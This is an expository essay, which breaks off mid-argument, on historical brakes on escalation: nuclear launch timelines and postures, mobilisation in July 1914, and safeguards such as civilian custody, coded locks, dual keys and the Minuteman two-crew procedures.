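# Human hesitation and friction as historical brakes on escalation

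## What counts as a brake on escalation, and how to test whether it worked

Human hesitation and the friction that armed forces build into their procedures may explain why some crises and false alarms of the past century did not turn into wars. The question is how much they contributed.

Escalation is a step that makes a confrontation more violent, widens its geographic scope or raises either side's readiness for war. A brake is any delay, doubt, refusal or rule that stops or slows such a step. Brakes are as old as armies, but they matter more now that there are nuclear weapons. Lewis points out in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* that a Russian missile would reach the United States in about thirty minutes, and that an American president who ordered a launch in reply could not take the order back if the warning turned out to be false. War could therefore begin by mistake. In *False Alarms,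 True Dangers?*, Barrett describes an inadvertent conflict as one that starts when a state misreads an exercise, a weather phenomenon or a malfunction as an attack or a provocation. A false alarm is a warning of attack when no attack is under way. A close call is an event that someone says came near to war or nuclear use, though how near is often disputed.

### Four kinds of brake

Delay is the simplest brake. Someone with the power to act waits, though they may believe the report and have no objection to the order, which allows time for a second sensor reading or a message from the other side to arrive. Doubt is a judgement that a report is wrong or incomplete. Refusal means accepting that an order is genuine but not carrying it out. Designed friction is a delay or a requirement for agreement that planners write into a procedure so that it does not depend on the temperament of whoever is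 on duty.

Doubting an order is easily mistaken for refusing it. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, only one centre obeyed, and the officers at all the others recognised the order as an error. They disobeyed because they doubted the order, which gives little reason to think that they would have ignored one they believed.

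Designed friction can be very small. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of American nuclear forces. Operators had to take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, to send a missile warning report to regional commanders. In a crisis or a war, the site commander could reduce this to one action. Later rules may have replaced the instruction.

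### From sensor to leader

A missile warning is handled in stages, and what a brake can do depends on the stage at which it acts. The 2011 instruction divides the work into detection (picking out a launch from background noise such as the aurora or solar glare), discrimination (deciding whether the event threatens anyone the warning system is meant to protect) and notification (passing the result to command centres). It also acknowledges that planners can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but can never eliminate them.

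Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, set out the American sequence minute by minute for an attack by Russian land-based missiles.

| Minutes after launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust plume |
| 4 | Duty teams at Strategic Command and NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, report no, medium or high confidence in an attack |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers to a conference |
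| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president chooses an option and proves his identity with a code; the Pentagon transmits the order |
| 20–22 | Launch crews authenticate the order and unlock their missiles |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
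| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

Estimates of how long the president has to decide vary. Blair's timetable allows seven minutes, and in The Japan Times (2017) he put the limit at ten. Lewis allows two or three at best. Much of the difference may come from whether the president is assumed to wait for radar to confirm the attack before considering a reply. On Blair's figures, that confirmation might not come until minute 15, which would leave about two minutes.

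The duty teams have more influence than their rank suggests. They cannot order a launch, but if they report no confidence at minute four, the sequence usually stops before the president hears of it. The senior advisers are in a weaker position than one might expect. Blair notes that they sometimes fail to join the call in time, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

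The Soviet sequence had more steps before anything irreversible. As Podvig reconstructs it, an alarm went from the satellite control centre to the command post of the early-warning army, then to the Air Defence Forces and then to the General Staff, though some alarms seem to have travelled the whole way automatically. The General Staff's duty officer would set up a conference call that probably had to include the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they could send a "preliminary command", which switched on the channels that could carry a launch order. This step was needed because in peacetime the forces were physically unable to execute a launch. The General Staff would then wait for positive confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Chatham House, the London policy institute, estimates eight to fifteen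 minutes for checking a warning in 1983, the year duty officer Stanislav Petrov reported a satellite alarm as false.

### Launch postures and the always/never problem

How much a warning matters depends on what a state plans to do when it receives one. Under launch on warning, a state fires because its sensors report an attack, before any warhead has exploded. Under retaliation after attack, it waits until it has been hit, then fires whatever weapons survive. Launch under attack means firing while the attack is in progress, but the term is used in two ways. Lewis uses it as Americans generally do, for firing after Russian missiles have taken off but before they hit their targets, which is the same as launch on warning. Podvig uses it only for firing after the first detonations. He got the distinction from Gennady Khromov, an official who had worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission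 since the 1960s and whose notes the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019) published. According to Khromov, the Soviet Union never relied on launch on warning.

Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it for practical reasons. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy the Soviet force in its silos, and Soviet radars, which stood on Soviet soil, could not detect incoming missiles early enough to leave time for a decision. In the early 1980s the Soviet military moved towards launch under attack in Podvig's sense, at great expense, by hardening missiles so that they could fly out among nuclear explosions. Current practice is less certain. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has listed reliable data on a missile launch among the grounds for nuclear use. Podvig suspects that the basic procedure has not changed, because the geography is the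 same, but the statement may equally be meant literally.

In 1959 the science adviser Jerome Wiesner observed that sensors able to detect a Soviet launch would give the United States time to fire its missiles before the attack destroyed them. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, begins its history of "launch on warning" with this remark. A later declassified record, also published by the National Security Archive (2019), sets out a policy of not relying on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner" while leaving Soviet planners unsure what the United States would do. Contributors to War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, date the adoption of launch under attack to 1979. They propose making delay national policy by replacing it with "decide under attack", in which the president would wait for evidence of an actual attack. *Why America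 Has a Launch on Attack Option*, also in War on the Rocks, argues against relaxing the alert. It reasons that if the United States might launch at once, Russia must aim enough warheads at every silo to be sure of destroying it in the first strike, whereas if the United States will wait, Russia can strike, check the damage from space and strike again with fewer warheads.

Both positions respond to what the political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never problem, which is that nuclear weapons must always work when a leader properly orders their use and never work otherwise. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, explains why measures for one goal tend to harm the other. A leader who gives commanders the ability to fire in advance speeds up the response to an attack but leaves fewer people who could stop an unwanted launch. Strict central control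 does the reverse, and an enemy may hope to win by killing the few people in control. The American system favours the "always" side. *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* quotes Michael Hayden, a retired American general, as saying that it was "designed for speed and decisiveness", and not for debating the decision.

The "never" half of the problem was a real worry. Bennett, in *Historical Case Study*, recounts that General Curtis LeMay, then head of the US bomber force, told an official adviser that he would strike first if intelligence showed Soviet forces massing for an attack. When the adviser objected that this was not national policy, LeMay replied that it was his own policy.

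Arceneaux adds that some states, including Russia and North Korea, keep nuclear weapons under tight central control in peacetime but would, early in a crisis, give lower commanders the ability to fire them. Counting these states' safeguards in peacetime would therefore overstate how many remain in a crisis.

### Four questions for any episode

Stories of narrow escape usually combine the claims that there was a danger, that one person stood in its way, and that nobody else would have. Four questions help separate these claims.

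1. Was the danger or the order real?
2. Could this person have caused or stopped the next step?
3. Who else stood between that step and war?
4. What is the evidence: a contemporary document, an eyewitness, or a second-hand memory?

Lists of close calls do not establish what counts as a brake. Bennett counts thirteen contexts in which accidental or unauthorised nuclear use was conceivable, but he deliberately defines the category broadly because he would rather include an irrelevant case than miss one that matters. It covers any false alert that reached senior leaders, as well as Britain's despatch of ships with nuclear weapons aboard to the Falklands in 1982. False reports of an attack are dangerous because leaders may act on them. But accounts written long afterwards often confuse an order to prepare a weapon with an order to fire it.

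Answering the second question starts with the person's formal position. An officer whose consent the rules require has a veto, while one who can only report to superiors affects the outcome by influencing what others believe. A worried adviser on a conference call who may speak only when the president asks has neither of these powers.

The third question produces the sharpest disagreements. Chatham House looks for "critical nodes", the moments at which a different decision could have changed the course of events, and thinks the 1983 alarm could very easily have led to nuclear war. Podvig thinks that others in the chain would probably have recognised the alarm as false, and that in any case they could have sent only the preliminary command. The two accounts agree on most of what Petrov did but disagree about what the people above him would have done.

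A document from the time records what people reported and ordered before they knew the outcome. An eyewitness can add what he was thinking, but his account may have changed with retelling. A second-hand account can contain errors from both the witness and the person repeating it. Podvig finds almost no documents on Soviet accidents and has to work from semi-official histories, memoirs and interviews. Bennett points out that most known close calls are American partly because the United States has declassified more, so a count by country reflects declassification as well as danger. He adds that participants usually have reasons to play down a near miss and occasionally to exaggerate one.

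Even good evidence about an incident is not enough to calculate the odds of escalation. If the submarine officer Vasili Arkhipov was the only one of three senior officers to oppose firing a nuclear torpedo in October 1962, Bennett asks, was the chance that it would be fired one in three, or did Arkhipov usually win such arguments?

### Why the number of checks can mislead

A calculation with invented figures shows why the third question matters. Suppose a false alarm must get past three checks before anyone launches. If each check passes a false alarm with probability 0.1, and the checks fail independently, then one false alarm in a thousand gets through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). Now suppose a shared pressure, such as a crisis in which everyone expects an attack, raises each probability to 0.5. Then one in eight gets through (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125). Making each check five times as likely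 to fail has made the whole chain 125 times as likely to fail.

Average failure rates hide the problem. If one false alarm in ten arrives during a crisis, the overall share that gets through is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.125, or about 0.013. An analyst who knew only each check's average failure rate, 14 per cent, and multiplied the three rates together would get 0.003, which is too low by a factor of about five. Crisis alarms account for more than nine-tenths of the failures. Engineers call this common-cause failure, in which one fault or pressure defeats several safeguards at once.

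Nobody has good estimates of the real probabilities. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models how false alarms might lead to war, using fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of failures that produce an accident. Barrett and colleagues concede in the appendix that there is little public data even on how often warning conferences took place. The direction of the effect is better supported. Bennett argues that in a crisis, decision times shrink, officers relax safeguards, and people become readier to take an ambiguous signal for an attack, all at once. The rule that let a site commander drop the second button press in wartime fits his description. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) likewise places the greatest risk of a mistaken launch on warning in periods of tension. Barrett and colleagues also found that, in their model,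 keeping forces at a lower alert level for part of the time reduced the risk of inadvertent war, because leaders would be less likely to conclude that an ambiguous event was an attack. They wanted further study of the effect on deliberate war before recommending it.

Expectations can also make alarms easier to dismiss. Podvig thinks this was true for Soviet officers, because they expected nuclear war to come only after a long crisis and knew their equipment was unreliable. This too influences every check, but on an ordinary day the influence is helpful.

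A brake's value is how much it reduces the probability of war. Suppose an officer stops a false alarm that two other checks might still have caught. If each check had a 0.1 probability of letting the alarm through, the officer removed a 0.01 chance of a launch. If each had a 0.5 probability, he removed a 0.25 chance, and if there were no other checks, he removed the entire chance. The same refusal, at the same personal risk, can therefore matter greatly or hardly at all. The estimate must also account for what would have happened after a launch. Khromov told Podvig that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated against a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, if they thought it was an accident.

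## July 1914: doubts that did not stop mobilisation

In the last days of July 1914, the German emperor, the German chancellor and the Russian tsar each tried to stop or limit a step towards war, but none of their attempts lasted. The crisis had begun on 28 June with the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austrian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary held Serbia responsible and sent it an ultimatum on 23 July. Germany backed Austria-Hungary, and Russia backed Serbia. France was Russia's ally. Britain leaned towards France and Russia but had not said whether it would fight.

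Much of the argument was about mobilisation, which meant calling up reservists and sending them by rail to the frontiers. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) notes that mobilisation could multiply an army's strength in two weeks. In principle a government could mobilise and then wait. The leaders of 1914 also had days to think, whereas a president facing a missile attack has minutes. Their failure shows that time alone is not enough to prevent escalation.

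### Four attempts to slow down

Wilhelm II read Serbia's reply to the ultimatum on the morning of 28 July. He wrote on it that "every pretext for war falls to the ground", as translated in the blog post *Kaiser Wilhelm I* (2014). Until then he had mocked any sign of Austrian moderation. He now favoured what historians call the "Halt in Belgrade", in which Austria would occupy the Serbian capital, just across the border, and stop there while the powers negotiated. *The First World War*, a history of Austria-Hungary's part in the conflict, lists three possible reasons for the change: he may have grasped the risk, begun to fear that Britain would fight, or merely wanted to look peaceful. The evidence does not show which is right. He wrote the note for his own officials, which counts a little against the last explanation.

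Austria declared war on Serbia the same day. According to the German ambassador in Vienna, whom Van Evera quotes, it did so to forestall any attempt at mediation. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, then weakened the proposal before passing it on. He told the ambassador to avoid giving any impression that Germany wanted to hold Austria back. He explained that the aim was to let Austria cripple the Serbian nationalist movement without a world war or, if a world war was unavoidable, to improve the conditions in which Germany would fight it. These instructions were consistent with the policy that Jarausch (1969), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, calls a "calculated risk". Bethmann wanted Austria to win a local war and accepted the danger of a larger one, in the hope of splitting Russia, France and Britain.

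The next attempt was Russian. On 29 July Nicholas II approved general mobilisation, which would have called up troops against Germany as well as Austria. That evening, after a telegram from Wilhelm, he cancelled the order and allowed only a partial mobilisation against Austria. He had full authority to do this, but the halt lasted less than a day. His generals told the ministers that no plan for a partial mobilisation existed, and that improvising one would disrupt the railways so badly that a general mobilisation could not follow. On 30 July the chief of staff, General Yanushkevich, told the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, that Russia might lose the war "before we had time to unsheath our sword". Nicholas gave way, and general mobilisation began that evening. Van Evera suspects that the generals exaggerated the difficulties of a course they already opposed.

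Meanwhile Bethmann had changed his mind. In *New Light on 1914?*, Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017) debate why. In the main essay, the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that German leaders had thought Russia was bluffing until they learned of its partial mobilisation on 29 July. At 3 a.m. on 30 July, Bethmann demanded that Austria accept a negotiated settlement, and refused to let it drag Germany "wantonly and without regard to our advice" into a world war. Later that day Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, urged Austria to mobilise because "every hour of delay makes the situation worse". The Austrians therefore had contradictory messages from Berlin. Emperor Franz Joseph rejected mediation on the grounds that it was too late, since Russia had already mobilised and his own troops were marching on Serbia.

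On 31 July Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stop its military measures. No answer reached Berlin, according to the German government's own account, reprinted in *The July Crisis*, and Wilhelm ordered mobilisation on 1 August. That afternoon a report from London suggested that Britain might keep France out of the war if Germany did not attack in the west. Wilhelm asked Moltke to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke replied that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised" and that the result would be a disorganised mob without supplies. Van Evera quotes this reply second-hand from Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, and adds that German soldiers, like the Russians, overstated how hard it would be to change the plan. The report from London turned out that evening to be a misunderstanding and the western deployment went ahead, so it is not known what Moltke would have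 done if Wilhelm had insisted.

### Why delay looked dangerous

Military leaders on every side believed a short delay could decide the war. General Joffre, the French commander, told his government that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Moltke warned in a memorandum of 28 July that Germany's military position was getting worse "from day to day". But the Prussian war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, thought at one point that Germany could safely mobilise two or three days after Russia because it would still finish mobilising first, though at other moments he too wanted to move early.

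In Van Evera's reconstruction, governments usually detected signs of a rival's secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and decided on a response within one or two days, so a country could gain at most about two to four days by going first. Russia ordered general mobilisation at 6 p.m. on 30 July. Berlin had reliable confirmation by 11.45 a.m. the next day and ordered its own preliminary measures at 1 p.m.

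Leaders most feared mobilising second when they thought the other side could prepare in secret. In 1912 Austria had mobilised in Galicia, near the Russian border, without Russian intelligence noticing, and the Russian command was determined not to let it happen again. Sazonov also seems to have hoped that Russia's own general mobilisation would stay secret for a while, but red posters announced it, and the German ambassador carried one into the foreign ministry on the first morning.

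Germany had a more specific reason to hurry. Its war plan, named after the former chief of staff Alfred von Schlieffen, relied on mobilising faster than Russia. Most of the army would go west and defeat France, then turn east before the Russians were ready. Each day Russia prepared before Germany mobilised left Germany less time to defeat France.

Germany's planned route to France ran through Belgium and depended on a railway junction controlled by the fortress of Liège. Moltke had written before the war that the Germans could take Liège only by surprise, before the Belgians fortified the gaps between its forts. The plan therefore called for special units to attack Belgium and Luxembourg immediately after the mobilisation order, long before the rest of the army was ready. German troops entered Luxembourg on 1 August, the day of the order. Germany had no plan for mobilising and then waiting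 at the frontier, so mobilisation led automatically to war.

### Did the timetables cause the war?

The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that mobilisation timetables very largely drove the powers into war in 1914. RealClearBooks' *Who Really Started the First World War?* (2011) treats his *The Struggle for Mastery in Europe* (1954) as the classic picture of the outbreak as an automatic process that took most decisions out of politicians' hands. The title of a later Taylor book, *War by Timetable* (1969), gave the idea its slogan. The plans relied on speed and fixed railway schedules, so when one power started its trains, its rivals felt they had to start theirs, and statesmen who had meant only to threaten found themselves at war.

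Nicholas's experience fits this account well. He had genuine doubts and acted on them, but his staff told him that the railways could not accommodate the change. But the account does not explain why the staffs had made such plans.

Van Evera's explanation is a "cult of the offensive" in Europe's armies. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defence much stronger than attack, yet generals and politicians believed the opposite. They thought a small advantage in numbers could win a quick victory, so a lead of two or three days seemed very valuable, and mobilising without attacking seemed to waste it. Van Evera argues that they could have let a rival go first if they had understood how strong defence was. He calls the war pre-emptive only "in some modest measure" and does not claim it was simply an accident. He thinks German leaders preferred a war against France and Russia to the status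 quo, provided that Austria joined in and the German public believed the cause was just.

Trachtenberg is more doubtful that the soldiers' schedules overwhelmed the politicians, and he points out that the idea conveniently excuses the politicians. Russian and French leaders knew that they were running a serious risk of war. On 24 and 25 July the Russian government decided on preparations that would let it mobilise faster later. It tried to keep them secret, which it would have had no reason to do if it had thought them safe. On 30 July the French advised the Russians to claim that they were slowing down while carrying on.

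Trachtenberg accepts much of the case against Russia's general mobilisation, which cut short a negotiation that might have succeeded. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, had told Germany on 29 July that mediation could win Austria "every possible satisfaction". Two days later he was ready to tell France and Russia that Britain would stand aside if they rejected a reasonable German proposal. But Trachtenberg adds that the governments had become interested in negotiating only because of the danger of war. Bethmann turned on Austria because Russia had begun to mobilise. The measures that made him hesitate also left less time for his hesitation to have any effect.

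The value of Nicholas's cancellation depends on what Germany would have done if he had kept to it. Van Evera thinks that Germany apparently decided to attack when it heard of the partial mobilisation, before it knew of the general one. In that case the cancellation would not have prevented war even if Nicholas had held firm. In Trachtenberg's account, Bethmann responded to the same news by seeking a settlement, and the story "could easily have been different". The political scientist Dale Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg in the forum that Jervis and colleagues published, regards the order of the mobilisations as a distraction because Germany wanted a continental war anyway. Bethmann's telegram of 30 July is hard to reconcile with Copeland's view unless, as Van Evera suggests, German leaders had wanted a war without Britain and drew back when they saw that they would not get one.

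Levy gives less weight to anyone's choices in the final days. He concludes that war was already likely when the archduke died, given the alliances, the leaders' interests and each state's domestic problems. Decision-makers had only a little room to manoeuvre, and it shrank as the crisis went on. Historians are unlikely to settle the matter soon, since each consensus on the war's origins has proved "fragile and short-lived", as 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* observes. Even so, the strict version of the timetable argument is hard to defend, because Germany had backed Austria and Russia had started its secret preparations well before any railway schedule forced them to act. The schedules mattered most at the end, when they prevented leaders who were trying to turn back from doing so.

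### A chain that carries doubt and a plan that can wait

Hesitation could slow escalation in 1914 only if it reached the people carrying out the orders and their plans allowed them to wait. Wilhelm's doubts on 28 July did not fully reach Vienna because Bethmann diluted them when he passed them on. Bethmann's own doubts did not get through two days later because Moltke had a separate line to the Austrians. Nicholas could stop his generals with a direct order, but they offered him only full mobilisation or retreat.

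Secrecy made things worse. The German army hid the plan for Liège so well that Bethmann did not know of it, and possibly Wilhelm did not either. Neither man could have judged properly how little time would remain after a mobilisation order. Foreign governments knew even less. The German ultimatum threatened Russia with mobilisation without explaining that this meant an attack, and German officials had given Sazonov the distinct impression that it did not. British ministers spent the last days of peace on schemes that assumed negotiations could continue after the armies mobilised, and made little effort to keep Russia from mobilising, which was the step that mattered most.

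The German plan had no stage, like the Soviet preliminary command, at which commanders could prepare and then stop. The plan of Moltke's uncle, chief of staff until 1888, had come closer to this. It called for defence in the west and a limited attack on Russia. Van Evera thinks that with such a plan Germany would not have needed to take Liège, and that the war might have stayed in Eastern Europe.

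German planners assumed that France would attack as soon as Germany was busy in the east, and they had some grounds for this. On 30 July General de Castelnau, the second-ranking officer in the French army, wrote that he had told the highest authorities that France would never have a better strategic opportunity. If Germany had waited, it might still have had to fight in the west, but it would have been defending, which was the stronger position in 1914.

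## Two-person rules, launch codes and dual keys since 1945

After 1945 the United States deliberately built delay into its forces, unlike the German planners of 1914. It began by keeping atomic bombs away from the crews who would drop them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of all atomic weapons to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, and let the president transfer them to the armed forces if he thought it necessary. A bomber crew therefore could not carry out an atomic attack until civilians had handed over a bomb.

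### Civilian custody and its erosion

The armed forces wanted custody of the bombs from the start. The US Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a declassified internal account, traces two decades of the argument. Officers said that they needed instant access and could not rely on a weapon they had never handled. In a memorandum he drafted in 1948, General Kenneth Nichols added that wherever two masters control a single function, "there is room for failure to act". Nichols meant this as a criticism, but making room for failure to act is also the purpose of a two-person rule. David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, refused to give up custody. President Truman took his side that summer, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, and declared custody of atomic weapons a proper function of the civil authorities.

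In practice, the civilian Atomic Energy Commission depended on the military. At one storage site in about 1950, eleven commission employees worked with roughly 500 military personnel, who inspected and maintained the weapons. The design of the bombs was a stronger obstacle to their use, because early bombs needed a nuclear capsule that could be kept apart from the rest of the weapon. In 1950 Truman let the forces store the other parts in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers, but the commission kept the capsules in the United States, so aircraft would have had to fly them out before anyone could use the bombs.

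Civilian custody of nuclear capsules did not remain an obstacle for long. Truman sent a small number of capsules to Guam in 1951, and President Eisenhower released more. In 1955 Eisenhower ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission would keep custody of weapons with a yield above 600 kilotons, even at military bases, so the commission posted civilian custodians at bomber bases and on ships. This proved impractical at sea, and from 1956 the base commander or ship's captain acted as the commission's custodian. One man then held both roles, custodian and user, although the rules still treated them as separate.

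Delay had come to look like a fault. When a practice alert in June 1955 revealed delays in releasing nuclear weapons, Eisenhower approved a procedure under which the Atomic Energy Commission would automatically hand over its remaining stock if a senior commander declared a defence emergency. A revision in 1960 gave that decision to the Joint Chiefs of Staff or a higher authority. By then the armed forces already had custody of about 82 per cent of the stockpile. The commission gave up the rest in 1967, having concluded that its role served no practical purpose and that ending it would cut 36 posts and save $293,000 a year. According to the US Department of Defense, the time for operational decisions had shrunk from hours to minutes.

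### American weapons on allied aircraft

From the late 1950s the United States also supplied warheads for its NATO allies' forces. American custodians were supposed to control each warhead so that nobody could take it without permission except by force. They could do this well with slower weapons, such as the Honest John rocket. The custodian kept the warhead in storage. If an alert required him to mount it on the rocket, he held back the capsule or arming plug, without which it could not explode, until he had authenticated an order to fire.

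Faster weapons left less time for such precautions. In January 1960 NATO's supreme commander decided to keep some allied aircraft on alert with complete American bombs aboard. Two aircraft in a squadron might be ready to leave within fifteen minutes. Host-country troops were responsible for protecting the storage sites from attack and sabotage.

A subcommittee of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for Congress, toured NATO bases in Europe in late 1960 under Congressman Chet Holifield. It reported "serious doubt" that American custodians had enough control over the alert weapons to satisfy a law forbidding foreign governments to possess them. Defence officials had told Congress in 1958 that the nuclear components would stay separate from the aircraft and missiles. The subcommittee also wanted the weapons protected from rifle fire and recommended a permissive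 action link, or coded lock, for every nuclear weapon in NATO Europe.

National Security Archive commentary reprinted by OpEdNews describes the fear that American front-line commanders would fire their nuclear weapons on their own initiative if a stronger conventional force was about to overrun them, because waiting for the president might mean losing the weapons. It also quotes an official named Pender, who complained in 1961 that planning papers gave the impression that field units would fire "when and how they see fit".

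### The coded lock

A policy review for President Kennedy in 1961 recommended telling local commanders not to use nuclear weapons, even in self-defence, without authority from the president or someone he had delegated it to. A frightened commander could still disobey this instruction. In April 1962 Kennedy ordered the development of locks for the weapons assigned to allied forces. On 6 June the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those of American units. The following March, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) made the lock programme a top priority.

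A permissive action link keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the correct code. A higher headquarters holds the code and sends it to the unit guarding the weapon only when it authorises use. Without the code, a thief, a mutinous ally or a commander about to be overrun could not set off the weapon. This is safer than leaving an arming plug with a custodian at the site, who could panic or be threatened.

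The obvious drawback is that the code might not arrive. Commonplace Facts (2020), a history blog, quotes Jeffrey Lewis of the Monterey Institute as saying that the Air Force, and especially its Strategic Air Command, generally resisted technical safeguards because they might make the weapons harder to use. Progress was slow even with Kennedy's backing. In June 1965 a presidential directive still called for locks on weapons in continental Europe "at the earliest practicable date", starting with those on alert.

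Britain chose not to put coded locks on its submarines' missiles. A submarine might be out of contact when war began, and if an attack had destroyed London there might be nobody left to send a code. A lock could then stop the submarine from firing in the situation it was built for. Without locks, preventing an unauthorised launch depends much more on the crew.

### Dual keys for Thor

Britain's earlier arrangement for Thor, an American intermediate-range missile that it agreed to host in February 1958, gave each government a veto. The launch panel needed two keys, one held by an American custodian and the other by a British officer. This replaced the method used with Honest John, holding back part of the warhead, which would have made Thor too slow to fire. The warheads reached England in October 1958, and crews fitted them to the missiles in 1959.

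A two-person rule protects against one person acting alone, and a dual key also protects against one state acting alone. Either government could stop a launch by telling its officer not to turn his key. But both keys were at the site, so the veto depended on those officers obeying their governments and keeping hold of their keys. In the words of the 1978 history, American custody "hung by the thin thread" of one key. Senator Clinton Anderson argued that this amounted to joint control, which was less than the exclusive American custody Congress had intended. The Pentagon replied that the American key gave its holder overriding control of the launch. Anderson's description seems more accurate, since the American officer could prevent a launch but could not carry one out alone.

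Even so, the dual key was a considerable advance on earlier arrangements. In the late 1940s American and British air force commanders agreed by word of mouth to store atomic weapons in Britain, and Winston Churchill later gave his approval orally.

### Launching a Minuteman

Minuteman, the American land-based missile, has the fullest set of these safeguards. An order to fire reaches an underground launch control centre as a coded message no longer than a tweet (Blair, 2015). The two officers on duty authenticate it, then use the unlock code it contains to enable the missiles, which makes them ready to accept a launch command. In Wiese's Air Force article *The myth of the big red button*, an officer compares enabling the missiles to cocking a pistol.

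To fire, the crew must turn a key and three other switches at the same time. The four controls are too far apart for one person to work them all. Turning them sends a "launch vote" to the missile, which does not launch until a second crew in another control centre has also voted.

These rules also make it harder to stop a genuine launch. A crew can send a command to inhibit one, but Wiese explains that other crews can override it. If every crew underground were compromised, an aircraft could launch the missiles by radio. The personnel screening programme removes both people who might try to launch without an order and people who might not turn their keys when ordered.

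### The zeros dispute

For the first fifteen years of the Minuteman force, the unlock code may have been no obstacle. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), Bruce Blair claimed that the Air Force had set the code to eight zeros, which every crew knew. Blair, who worked out the minute-by-minute launch timetable, had served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974, partly as a Minuteman launch officer, according to the National Park Service. When a congressional committee asked about his claim, the military replied that such a code "has never been used to enable" Minuteman missiles. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) relayed Foreign Policy's report of the denial.

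Blair responded in 2015 by citing Air Force manuals. The 1973 edition shows a panel of eight numbered switches, to be set to zero "under normal conditions." This does not prove his claim, because a launch is not a normal condition. He added, however, that the launch checklist included a step for turning a switch to "enable" but none for entering a different code. A step for inserting an unlock code first appeared in the March 1978 edition.

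According to Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which Blair quotes, the command wanted to save money by employing fewer launch officers. They would be on duty more often, so it decided to let one officer sleep while the other kept watch. To make this safe, it had to remove the enable code from the control centres and send it with the launch order instead. The Air Force may have a narrow defence if it regarded the zeros as a blank setting rather than a code. But the official history indicates that until 1977 the crews had the means to unlock their missiles. Blair adds that they had been sleeping on duty all along, in breach of the two-person rule.

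His accusation that the Air Force defied Kennedy is weaker. The June 1962 memorandum covered weapons in NATO commands, but Minuteman was based in the United States. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that in August 1963 officials were still waiting for a feasibility report before deciding on locks for Minuteman.

Codes offered no protection against a fault in the missile's own equipment. According to the 1962 crew manual, after one type of alarm about half the conditions for launch had been met, and one more error or malfunction could start a countdown. Recalibrating the missile would prevent this for about two hours and forty minutes. After that, Blair writes, the only remaining idea was to park a truck on the silo lid, so that if the lid blew open, the truck might fall in and crush the missile.

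### Minot, 2007

In 2007 a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads on cruise missiles under its wing. Nobody noticed the warheads until after the flight. *Minot Misses Again. Lost Nuclear Launch Code*, by the American watchdog group POGO, lists the flight with other lapses from the period, including a failed security test at Minot and an accidental shipment of nuclear weapon parts to Taiwan. It also reports, citing unnamed sources, that an airman at Minot had taken a launch code home.

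Nobody at Minot was trying to use the warheads, so the flight was a failure of custody and not a close call. It still shows a limit of the two-person rule, which depends on a second person noticing what the first does wrong. The team loading a bomber will not catch the mistake if all its members believe that the missiles are unarmed.

### When the order is genuine but wrong

Codes, keys and votes are meant to stop unauthorised use by a thief, a rogue officer or an ally acting alone, so they do not prevent an authorised launch ordered by mistake. If a president believes a false alarm and orders a launch, the message will be authentic, the code will work, and well-trained crews will carry out the order quickly. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) called for major changes to restrain a president who wanted to strike first without apparent cause and to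 prevent a president from being rushed into retaliation.

US presidents authorised some uses of nuclear weapons in advance, so a commander who misread an attack could have used them without a fresh presidential decision and without breaking any rule. In 1956 Eisenhower gave advance authority to use them in the air defence of the United States. Blair (2014) also describes declassified documents, obtained by the journalist Eric Schlosser, in which successive presidents gave conditional launch authority to others.

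The crews might still refuse, whether or not the law gives them the right to. Suppose, with invented figures, that each officer would refuse a wrongful order with probability 0.3 and fail to carry out a valid one with probability 0.05. If a launch requires all *n* officers to act, and they behave independently, a wrongful order is stopped with probability 1 − 0.7ⁿ and a valid order fails with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

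| Arrangement | Wrongful order stopped | Valid order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Two independent officers, both needed | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Four independent officers, all needed | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| Two or four who think alike, all needed | 0.30 | 0.05 |
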